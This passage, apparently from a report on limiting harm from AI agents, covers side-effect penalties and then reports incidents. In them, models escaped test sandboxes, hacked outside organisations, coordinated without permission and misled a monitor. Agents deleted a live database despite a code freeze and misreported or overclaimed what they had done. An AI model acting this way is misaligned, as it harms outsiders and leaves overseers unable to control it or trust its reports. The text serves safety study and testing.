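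Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed a measure that agents could compute in small simulated worlds. It counts how many possible states of the world the agent has put out of reach. Let S be the set of all states, and let r(x, s) measure how easily the agent can get from x to s, from 0 for never to 1 for immediately. If the world is now in state x and would otherwise have been in state x′, the penalty is

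(1/|S|) × Σ max(r(x′, s) − r(x, s), 0)

Suppose a room contains three vases, each either whole or broken, and ignore how long changes take. There are eight possible states, and the agent can reach all of them at the start. Breaking one vase leaves only four reachable, so relative reachability gives a penalty of 4/8. Breaking the second adds 2/8 and breaking the third adds 1/8, so the total penalty grows with each vase, though by less each time. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can still return to the starting state, gives its maximum penalty for the first vase and so provides no reason to spare the others.

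### Compared with what?

The penalty also depends on the baseline, x′, and an unsuitable baseline can make the agent behave worse than it would with no penalty. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent all change, whoever causes it. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a customer in a restaurant. The agent takes the sushi off the belt, because once someone has eaten it, the world can't return to its starting state.

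If the penalty measures impact against a world in which the agent never acted, the agent may undo its own good work. For example, an agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as impact. The agent collects its reward, then puts the vase back on the belt to avoid the penalty. A shop's agent with this penalty might refund a customer, record the complaint as resolved and then charge the card again.

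A stepwise baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, so the agent is penalised only once for rescuing the vase and gains nothing by putting it back. To account for delayed effects, the agent has to predict what would happen if it stopped after the action, and compare this with what would happen if it had never taken the action. Krakovna and colleagues found that relative reachability with the stepwise baseline avoided all of these problems in their simulated worlds.

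### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced the count of reachable states with the agent's ability to pursue other goals. They called the method attainable utility preservation, or AUP. The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. For each goal i, let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward the agent could still collect for that goal after taking action a in state s, with later rewards counting slightly less. Let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The agent then maximises

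R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

where R is the ordinary task reward and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, and the agent could collect 10 points for each after doing nothing. If an action changes these to 4 and 13, the penalty is (6 + 3)/20 = 0.45. With λ = 0.67, a task reward of 1 falls to about 0.70.

The formula penalises gains as well as losses because an agent that resists being switched off becomes better able to pursue almost any goal. The random goals are useful because many goals depend on the same things. If an agent breaks a factory's machines, it can no longer make any of their products, including the one its designer turns out to want.

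Turner and colleagues tested variants of AUP in five small grid worlds. Depending on the world, the agent had to avoid wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, or stopping a pallet on its way to a person. In the table, "yes" means the agent achieved the best possible outcome.

| Method | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
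|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability, never-acted baseline | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AUP, never-acted baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AUP, penalising losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, learning without a model of the world | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
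| Full AUP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The full version had a stepwise baseline and used a perfect model of the world to look nine steps ahead. The version without a model failed the off-switch test because it compared only the immediate effects of each action, and the benefit of disabling the switch comes later. Most of the differences come from the baseline and from whether gains count. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used their design choices. In the crate world, five random auxiliary goals were enough to prevent the side effect.

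These worlds had only dozens of states. A year later, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied AUP to SafeLife, a game with billions of states. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. The agent earned points for creating or removing certain cells. It earned none for green cells, so the damage to them measured its side effects.

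The researchers used a single auxiliary goal. They let the agent act at random for 100,000 steps, trained a neural network to compress what it saw into one number, and made that number the goal. The agent then spent a million steps learning how well it could pursue this goal, and usually another 3.9 million learning the task with the penalty. The table compares the results with those of the same learning method without the penalty.

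| SafeLife task | Side effects with AUP | Task reward with AUP |
|---|---|---|
| Creating cells, easy levels | 28% of the original | Higher |
| Creating cells, more green cells nearby | 63% | Lower |
| Creating cells, with others appearing at random | 39% | 111% of the original |
| Removing cells | About 75% | About the same |

AUP reduced side effects in all four tasks and lowered the reward in only one, an impressive result for a goal that contained no information about green cells. But the researchers tested each agent on the levels it had trained on, and the results varied with the levels. In a separate set of runs on the easy task, AUP left just over half of the side effects instead of 28%. Adding more auxiliary goals should have helped but made the results worse, and the researchers could not explain why. The penalty also did not protect against serious mistakes during training.

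### Learning what cannot be undone

An agent can also learn from experience which changes are irreversible. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans) mentions a 2019 method by Rahaman and colleagues that learns an "arrow of time", based on the idea that irreversible actions tend to leave the world more disorderly. In 2021, Grinsztajn and colleagues trained a neural network to predict which of two moments in an agent's experience came first. A whole vase can break but a broken one never becomes whole again, so the network can easily order the two moments. If it is confident about the order, the change is probably irreversible, and the agent can avoid the action that causes it. They tested this in simulated worlds, including Sokoban, a puzzle in which a box pushed into a corner is stuck there.

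This method requires no list of harms and no auxiliary goals. But the agent has to see irreversible changes, or similar ones, before it can recognise them, and many irreversible changes are the purpose of its work. For example, the shop's orders always go from packed to delivered, so a network that had learned this sequence could discourage the agent from delivering anything.

### What impact penalties miss

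A baseline of doing nothing has the same weakness as a fallback that just stops, because inaction can be dangerous. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, an agent driving on a motorway would probably crash if it did nothing. The crash would then be the baseline, and the penalty for departing from it would discourage the agent from steering to safety.

The stepwise baseline also removes good reasons to clean up. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The agent is penalised for the broken vase when it opens the door, and closing the door does not reduce that penalty. Lindner and colleagues conclude that existing baselines are unsatisfactory because they either allow an agent to undo its task or discourage it from undoing its side effects.

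AUP can miss serious harm because it measures only what the agent itself can still achieve. If the shop's agent emails customers' card details to a stranger, it can still do nearly everything it could before, so its penalty may be close to zero. Turner and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that effects far from the agent might not show up in its auxiliary goals. Relative reachability could detect the leak, but only if the description of the world included what strangers know.

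Penalties can also be too sensitive. In a chaotic world, any action may change next month's weather, and an agent that predicts consequences well will notice more of these changes. If the penalty can't distinguish a slightly different rain shower from a hurricane, it will either stop the agent from doing anything or be too weak to prevent real damage. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) still described a formal definition of low impact as elusive.

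This makes the weight of the penalty hard to set. A designer could start with a very high weight, so that the agent does nothing, and lower it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the agent might do nothing for a million such steps and then act dangerously at the next, because there may be no safe range in between. The experiments found a usable range, but it was sometimes narrow. In SafeLife, AUP worked well at a weight of 0.1, became more cautious at 0.5 and stopped moving at higher weights.

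### A penalty that adjusts itself

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted AUP to language models and let the penalty's weight change during use. One model proposes actions and scores them. Several weaker models, the overseers, rate each action and a cautious default, and the penalty is the total difference between their ratings of the two. A program then picks the action with the best score after the penalty, so this version needs no retraining.

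After each action, the program observes a loss ℓ and updates the weight:

new λ = old λ + η(ℓ − α)

Here α is the rate of violations the operator will accept, and η is the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.1, a violation with a loss of 1 raises the weight by 0.09, and each harmless action lowers it by 0.01. Nine harmless actions therefore cancel out one violation, which keeps the long-run rate near 10%. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss settles at or below α even if an adversary chooses the situations, provided the default action is always harmless and the overseers always rate other actions differently from it.

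They tested this on two text adventure games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark in which players can gain by lying, stealing or killing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 rated its options for harm, honesty and other concerns. The table shows averages over ten runs of 100 steps.

| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
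|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Always the default action | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |

Violation rates were close to their targets or below them. In the first game, the loosest target cut violations by about 40% without reducing the reward, but in the second it reduced the reward by about a fifth. A test on coding tasks also kept violations near the target but made the agent less useful. The games were a favourable setting because the program received immediate feedback on every violation. Another copy of Sonnet 4.5 counted the violations, and the same counts determined the default action, so the default's violation rate was zero by construction.

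Overman and Bayati also compared the adjustable weight with ordinary AUP, which has a fixed weight, in a grid world where an agent crosses land that is full of animals in summer and nearly empty in winter. In a 70-step summer run, AUP harmed 88 animals and the adjustable version harmed 61. In winter, AUP harmed only 19 but spent up to 33 steps in a row waiting, while the adjustable version harmed 55 and explored almost twice as many squares. Over both seasons, the adjustable version, which holds the violation rate near a target rather than minimising harm, harmed 116 animals, compared with 107 for AUP.

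In the adventure games, a killing and a trespass each count as one violation, so an operator with a loss limit can't tell from a 5% target how bad the worst 5% may be. Overman and Bayati write that their method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes and should be combined with monitoring of individual actions. The weight rises only after a loss, so the method can't learn from a disaster until one has happened.

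## Why limits weaken as systems become more capable

An operator sets a limit for the current system, and the next system may be able to get around it. Anthropic writes that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected paths to a goal, often around restrictions nobody thought to write down.

In July 2026, OpenAI models left an isolated test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached three organisations through test environments that it and a testing partner had mistakenly left connected to the internet. These cases are useful mainly as evidence of how limits fail. Nobody can infer from them how often a customer's agent would do the same, because both companies were measuring hacking skills and had switched off some of their usual safeguards.

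### Permitted steps and unintended access

Most limits apply to single actions, but a sequence of permitted actions can also do harm. Anthropic has seen Claude look through a project's history during a coding test and find the answers there. Reading the history is an ordinary step for a coding agent, and only the result defeated the test. An agent with 20 permitted actions can arrange them into 3.2 million different five-step sequences, so no operator can review them all. A weak agent will rarely find a harmful sequence that also achieves its goal, but a stronger one can search for it. (Repeated choices weaken a quantilizer's guarantee for a similar reason.)

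An operator can instead limit the combined result of the steps, by setting a total budget or checking the state each step would lead to. These limits cover sequences nobody foresaw, but only if a program can measure the harm, so a budget would not have stopped Claude from reading the test answers.

Agents can also obtain access that nobody meant to give them, as the PocketOS agent did when it found a token in an unrelated file. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that a review of its recent internal tests found several misconfigured sandboxes, and that models had exploited the errors, though without compromising any outside system. Such an error can go unnoticed for a long time if no agent can exploit it. Access can also grow after the operator approves it, because the owner of a remote tool can change what the tool does at any time.

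The best remedy is to block everything that hasn't been specifically allowed. In spring 2026 Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. It also reduced the number of accounts with standing access to customer data or to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A default block works even on routes the operator doesn't know about, but somebody has to approve each legitimate exception.

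### Output that does its damage later

A sandbox limits what an agent's programs can do, but not what people do with the agent's output. Suppose an online shop's coding agent can only propose changes on a separate branch. If an employee merges a faulty discount rule the agent wrote, the shop's website runs it with access to every order. The possible damage then depends on the website's permissions rather than the agent's. A more capable agent may increase this risk, because a long run of good changes encourages employees to approve new ones without checking them carefully.

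The shop can put a separate limit on the merged code. If it releases each change to 1% of its 40,000 customers first, a fault reaches 400 people before anyone decides whether to continue. Advice is harder to contain this way because a client may act on bad legal advice immediately, and the loss may appear years later.

Nobody can undo a disclosure, and a more capable agent can find and copy more information before anyone stops it. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset during the July incident. Keeping information out of the agent's reach is still the only dependable limit.

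### Copies that work together

The formula for the maximum loss multiplies the loss one copy can cause by the number of copies that can fail together. The result is too low if the copies cooperate. For example, two people who each know half of a safe's combination can open it together, although neither could take anything alone.

The OpenAI models were supposed to work separately on different tasks, but they communicated without permission, divided the work and continued what others had started. OpenAI concluded that this amplified their abilities well beyond those of any single agent. In one exchange, an agent paused because it doubted that an action was authorised, then went ahead when another agent told it to. Copies of a model don't always fail together. Some agents saw what the group was doing and declined to take part, but their refusals did not stop the rest.

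An operator can reduce this risk by closing the channels between copies, giving them one shared budget, and making sure a single command stops them all. OpenAI is also training its models to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them.

### Flaws in the software that enforces the limit

OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but its models still escaped by combining previously unknown flaws. Passing a test shows only that the testers could not break the sandbox with the skill and time they had, so a sandbox that contained one model needs to be tested again with a more capable one.

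A second and third boundary help if they fail for different reasons. If each of three boundaries has a one in ten chance of failing, and the failures are independent, all three will fail one time in 1,000. But a model skilled enough to break the first is more likely than average to break the others, so the real figure will be higher. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company has redesigned its controls so that one compromised program or service does not by itself open a route to the internet.

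Defenders can use the same abilities. OpenAI tests its boundaries with simulated attacks by its own models and expects models to soon do most security work. This could let limits improve along with the systems they contain, if defenders find and repair each flaw before another model uses it.

### Limits that people raise themselves

A limit can also weaken without any technical failure, because people choose to relax it. Anthropic now routinely gives Claude access that the company would have refused a year earlier. It says that as agents take on work that once needed a person or a team, not using them means giving up more, which favours wider access. Experienced users of Claude Code also automatically approve actions about twice as often as new users, although they interrupt the agent more often too.

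It can be sensible to give a better model wider access, but the operator may misjudge the tradeoff between fewer errors and larger losses. Suppose the shop's old agent made a serious error in one task out of 1,000 and could lose at most $1,000 each time, an average of up to $1 per task. The new agent makes such errors a tenth as often, so the shop lets it handle payments of up to $100,000. The average loss can now reach $10 per task, but because the shop would see fewer errors, it might conclude that the agent had become safer.

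The shop can avoid this by treating each increase in access as a new decision, with a new estimate of the worst loss.

### Who bore the losses

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company ran the tests on separate infrastructure with no access to its own sensitive systems or its customers' data. That limit worked, but the losses fell on outsiders who had not agreed to take part, which is the problem Short raised about Wildavsky's argument. One organisation lost control of login credentials and a database with several hundred rows of live data, and Anthropic later added that the model had also deleted records. In another incident, harmful code from a model ran on 15 outside systems.

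OpenAI's customers were also unaffected, but the company's internal research systems were compromised along with Hugging Face's. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the models also broke into four other services, and that experts estimate the computing for OpenAI's investigation cost $4 million to $15 million. Meta disclosed a similar case in August, in which a model it was developing hacked an outside system after a testing company made a configuration error (Office of Rep. Lieu, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026).

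An operator's list of worst losses should therefore include damage to other people's systems if the agent has the skill to attack them and any possible route to the internet. A list based only on the access the operator meant to grant would have left out all of these victims.

### How long nobody noticed

One OpenAI team saw signs of unauthorised communication and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand how important those signs were. The models broke into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. Hugging Face publicly reported an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI's own security alert came only on 19 July.

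Anthropic took longer to detect its three incidents. The earliest dated from April, and the company found it in July, after OpenAI's disclosure had prompted a review. Anthropic could reach two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic that nothing in its response suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed.

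In the formula for the maximum loss, t₁ was therefore about eight days for OpenAI and up to seven months for Anthropic. Each Claude run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so the attacks had finished long before anyone looked. By then, even an excellent procedure for stopping the agents would have been useless.

### Six runs out of 141,006

Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The three incidents involved six of those runs, about one in 23,500. Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. By the repeated-error formula, a random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six, and a 10% sample about a 47% chance. For a 95% chance, Anthropic would have needed to check about 39% of the runs. Sampling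 works well for common errors, but for rare and serious ones an operator needs an automatic check on every run. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts with a simple filter, then used Claude to examine the 9.2 million it flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

The figure of one in 23,500 also doesn't measure how often a model would misbehave when given the opportunity. Anthropic recreated the conditions of the incidents in a simulation, including a task that the model could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. Claude Mythos 5, one of the models involved, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Before doing so, they always wrote that they thought the environment was simulated, which it was, so these rates may not carry over to real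 systems. Still, the incidents were rare mainly because the circumstances were rare, so an operator who put an agent into those circumstances every day could not count on a rate of one in 23,500.

### What the companies changed

For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks for rewards. Forlini reports that the company had never before paused any development over safety. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face alone, because OpenAI had also found that its forthcoming model Astra might have critical hacking abilities.

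The company now monitors all training and testing that involves tools for its more capable models. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning. For the most serious kind of alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. This would cut the time taken to halt the activity from over a week to about an hour, but only for behaviour the monitor detects. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers.

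Anthropic paused external hacking tests of its unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier parts of their reinforcement learning. Nolan (2026) describes it as the second of the leading labs to disclose such a pause. Anthropic acknowledged that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Its tests now have a classifier that can block an escape attempt, end the task and alert a person. Outside testers must verify before every test that the environment is sealed.

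When Anthropic ran its new blocking monitors on the incidents, they reliably caught the behaviour. The classifiers from Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three main incidents. But a monitor that reads an agent's explanations can repeat the agent's mistakes. A third kind of monitor, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that the systems under attack were simulated.

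### Releasing a model slowly

A developer can also limit the damage a model does by restricting who uses it. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which used it to secure their own software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. This evidence supports Anthropic's caution, though perhaps less strongly than the first announcement suggested.

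The restriction gave defenders about two months. In June Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. An Anthropic manager called that release "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI also held back Astra, the first model it rated Critical for hacking ability, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the company delayed the model by some weeks and then gave it to a small group first.

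A slow release reduces the number of tasks and copies at the start, when the developer knows least about the model. It cannot prevent harm inside the developer's company, and an unreleased research model caused most of the damage at Hugging Face. Its protection is also temporary, because OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones that anyone can download, to reach similar abilities soon.

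### Are limits only temporary?

One conclusion is that limits can only delay a sufficiently capable system, as Bostrom feared, and that developers must eventually rely on alignment, meaning that the model reliably behaves as intended. The escape at OpenAI is the best evidence for this view, since the sandbox had passed its tests. Anthropic has also moved some way towards it. In July it described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. But its later assessment faulted the models for interpreting evidence in ways that justified continuing and for being willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic now writes that "Claude should behave appropriately when other layers fail."

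But alignment is not yet reliable enough to be the only safeguard. Anthropic's pre-release checks did not reveal that misbehaviour this serious was possible. One of its models stopped attacking when it recognised that its target was real, which looked like good judgement. But when researchers reran the model from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack, so a developer who had seen only the original run would have trusted it too much.

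The other conclusion is that better boundaries and slower releases can keep limits useful. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as planned, and closing a connection left open by mistake requires no scientific progress. OpenAI found that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) quotes the head of a cybersecurity firm who expects more such incidents and thinks control increasingly depends on what authority an AI has and which actions need approval.

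The second conclusion is more convincing for the systems in use now, partly because some limits depend very little on how capable the agent is. A refund account that contains $5,000 and has no overdraft cannot pay out $6,000. An agent cannot leak a medical record that isn't stored anywhere it can reach. Limits that rely on complicated software, or on a person noticing something, will weaken sooner. An operator who expects more capable models should move towards simpler limits, even if they are somewhat less convenient.

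### Limits hold better when the model is willing to stop

A model's chance of getting around a limit grows with repeated attempts, just as the chance of an error grows with repeated actions. If each independent attempt succeeds 0.1% of the time, a model that tries once and then reports the problem gets through one time in 1,000, while a model that tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting through. The limit is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the model's tendency to stop when it reaches one.

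The models in OpenAI's incident rarely gave up. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. A persistent agent with an impossible task has a reason to try things outside the rules, and plenty of time to do it. OpenAI is now training models to ask for clarification or stop safely when a task is broken, and rewarding them for how they work as well as for the result.

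Microsoft has proposed a rule of this kind in its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft published in September 2026 that covers the models it develops itself. Under the draft, a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, September 2026). The draft also bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*, 2026). Microsoft had not yet used it in training, and it is meant to guide development from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026), so nobody can yet say whether models trained on it will follow it. PocketOS's agent deleted the database despite its written instructions.

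A model that stops too easily is also a problem, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed in the tests of tool choice. Stopping is safe only if the work is left in a safe state. A model should keep trying permitted methods and stop when only forbidden ones remain, which takes more judgement than persistence or caution alone.

Good limits during training can help produce this disposition, and poor ones can undermine it. OpenAI found that one training run had rewarded increasingly complex cheating, including attempts to probe the limits of the model's tools. Anthropic tested the effect by training a model on 80 tasks with flaws that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model then broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, and it behaved worse than its earlier version and several public Claude models. A flawed limit can therefore do harm when a model gets past it, and more harm if training rewards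 the model for doing so.

Operators who buy a model can't retrain it, but they can make it easier for the model to stop. Anthropic asks its outside testers to confirm that each task is solvable and to state exactly which systems are in scope. It also tells them to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the second sentence may be false and doesn't forbid anything. Some experimental evidence supports this advice. When researchers added clues that an attack was unauthorised, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with it much less often.

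The shop can do the same for its refund agent by letting it pass refunds above the cap to an employee and counting that as a proper result. The agent can then respect the cap and still finish its work. If the shop judged the agent only by how many complaints it closed, the agent would have a reason to get around the cap.

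## Testing the limits and deciding what must still be prevented

To find out whether a limit holds, an operator has to try to break it, and try again whenever the model, its tools or its access change. Checking that safeguards work as intended, as Knight Capital did, isn't enough.

### Running a reckless agent on a copy

The test needs a copy of the environment without real customers, money or credentials. A well-behaved agent is a poor tester because it may never come near the limit. The operator can instead write a short program that does as much damage as the agent's access allows. The shop's program might send 500 refunds of $100 each as fast as the payment system accepts them.

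Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, used this kind of program to check their reconstructions of real incidents. A reckless program had to cause harm when the danger was present and none when it was absent, and a careful program had to cause none at all. The shop can test its cap of $5,000 a day in the same way, with three runs:

1. With the cap off, the reckless program should pay out $50,000. If it doesn't, the test itself is broken, and a good result in the next run would mean nothing.
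2. With the cap on, it should pay out no more than $5,000.
3. With the cap on, a careful agent should still get through an ordinary day's complaints.

The reckless program should then try the same harm in other forms. It could split the refunds between two sessions, run two copies at once, restart the limiter halfway through, or call the payment system from a shell. In one test by Wang and colleagues, a check blocked the pages that a website had listed as off limits to programs. When the researchers moved the data to an unlisted page, GPT-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model, fetched it in all three runs. They also instructed a model to act recklessly, which can reveal routes that a script's writer did not think of.

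The test copy should be as large as the real system, because a small copy can miss faults that appear only at full size. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, describes how Summer Yue, a director of AI safety research at Meta, tried an agent called OpenClaw on a small "toy" inbox, with instructions to check before acting, and then let it work on a much larger real one. The agent shortened its record of the conversation to save space, lost the instruction and deleted more than 200 emails.

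### Inspecting the result instead of the agent's report

After each run, the operator should check the ledger, the files, the sent mail and the network log, because the agent's own account is unreliable. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the final message from Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful runs, and the one from GPT-5.6-luna did so in 18 of 49.

Agents also report success when they have failed. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) altered websites to make tasks harder. Four of the six text-based agents declared almost every altered task complete, but 54–85% of those runs had failed. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return to a shop, received a forged success message and finished without checking the order's status.

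Some false reports consist mostly of true statements. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes to the wrong copy of the project, and reported "Done" even though the requested change never reached the right copy. A second agent's report may be no more reliable. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on its sub-agents' claims without verifying them.

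*Bounded Loops* (2026) recommends leaving the decision to a check that the agent cannot write to and measuring how often that check accepts a failure. The shop could plant 20 wrong refunds in its test ledger and count how many the check misses.

### Timing the stop

The operator measures the two delays in the maximum-loss formula, the time to notice the error and the time to stop the system, by starting the reckless program without warning the staff on duty. Timing ends when the last change reaches the copy, which may be some time after someone presses the stop button.

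*Stop Means Stop* (2026) examined whether the stop functions in frameworks for building agents do what the frameworks imply. Nothing further should happen once the user sees that a run has stopped, but in several cases tools kept running after the user cancelled the run. In one design, resuming a paused run repeated an action the agent had already completed. If that action were a refund, the customer would receive it twice.

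A stop can also work at one moment and fail at another. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends testing the stop before the model receives a request, while it is answering, while a tool is running, while an approval request is open, and during the wait before a retry. Some faults depend on split-second timing, so the tester should repeat the cases most sensitive to timing thirty times. At the end, no program the agent started should still be running.

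The staff also need to be able to reach the stop control. Yue couldn't stop OpenClaw from a phone and had to run to the computer. A test should therefore use whatever device the person on duty will have.

Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, had two language models classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in about 80% of them. When someone could have stopped an agent but nobody did, the missing element was usually technical. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar that brings them to a safe state. Perez objects that such rules rarely specify who may press the button or what counts as a safe state. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that whoever controls the environment should also be responsible for reversing the agent's effects when necessary, so tests should cover reversal as well as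 stopping.

### Restoring the backup for real

After Claude Code deleted the DataTalks.Club database, Grigorev found an entry in Amazon's event list for a backup made at 2 a.m. that day, but clicking on it opened nothing. He had relied on these backups without testing the full restore process.

In a realistic test, the operator should delete the copy, restore it using only the staff and credentials that would be available in an emergency at night, compare the contents with the original, and record how long the work took. In Grigorev's nightly test, creating the new database alone takes 20 to 30 minutes, so a real outage could hardly be shorter unless a restored copy was already available.

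### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 an agent made by Replit, whose platform lets people build software by describing it, deleted the live database of SaaStr, a community for software businesses. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, had been building an app with the agent for nine days. The database held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. According to SaaStr, the agent ignored eleven warnings in capital letters. When its queries returned nothing, it ran destructive commands against the app's database. SaaStr had not known that the development and live versions of the app shared that database.

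The agent then claimed that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin recovered the data manually, according to Fortune (2025), but someone who believed the agent might have given up.

Replit soon began to give each app separate development and live databases, and limited the agent to the development database. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the change would "prevent this categorically", Tom's Hardware reported. The claim is largely right for commands sent straight to the live database. But according to Replit's current documentation, when a user publishes an app, changes to the structure of the development database, including deleted tables and columns, also apply to the live one. An agent could therefore still delete a live table if the user publishes its work without noticing the deletion.

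The usual undo function would not bring the table back. Replit's *Data recovery* states that returning to an earlier checkpoint never changes the live database, which has its own recovery method. Replit says this method can restore data from up to seven days back on the Core plan. A user can test this on a throwaway app by asking the agent to drop a table, publishing the result and trying to restore the data.

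### Rebuilding real incidents with ROGUE-AI

The Replit deletion has several possible explanations, including a careless model, a shared database and an unclear task, and each calls for a different remedy. Wang and colleagues built ROGUE-AI, a system published in November 2026, to test which explanation is right.

AI agents collected 253 incident reports and checked each against the most detailed source they could open. Of these, 199 suited the method because the harm came from an action the agent involved had chosen and could be reconstructed without special training. Agents then built 108 offline replications of 96 incidents. A model from a different company reviewed each replication, and ordinary code determined whether harm had occurred.

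Each replication has an incident version, which contains the hazard that the report blames. Nearly all also have a matched control, which is meant to lack only that hazard. The effect of the hazard on a model is then

Pr(harm with the hazard) − Pr(harm without it)

In the Replit replication, a user asks an agent to repair a search function during a code freeze. The tests recreate a table in the live database, so an agent that runs them to check its repair wipes 1,206 records. In the control, the same tests use a temporary database. Models wiped the records in about half of the runs that used the live database and in none of the 15 control runs.

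This supports the view that the shared database caused the loss, although SaaStr describes a different cause, an agent that ran destructive commands after seeing empty results. The result also depends heavily on the model. GPT-5.6-luna did no harm in 60 further runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did harm in one of three, so most of the losses must have come from Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

Each of the five models ran every version three times. The table shows the percentage of runs with harm. The last two columns cover only incident runs.

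| Model | All incident versions | Controls | No attacker | Hidden or other untrusted instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 18 | 0 | 20 | 7 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 25 | 0 | 24 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19 | 1 | 26 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31 | 1 | 31 | 22 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33 | 0 | 29 | 28 |

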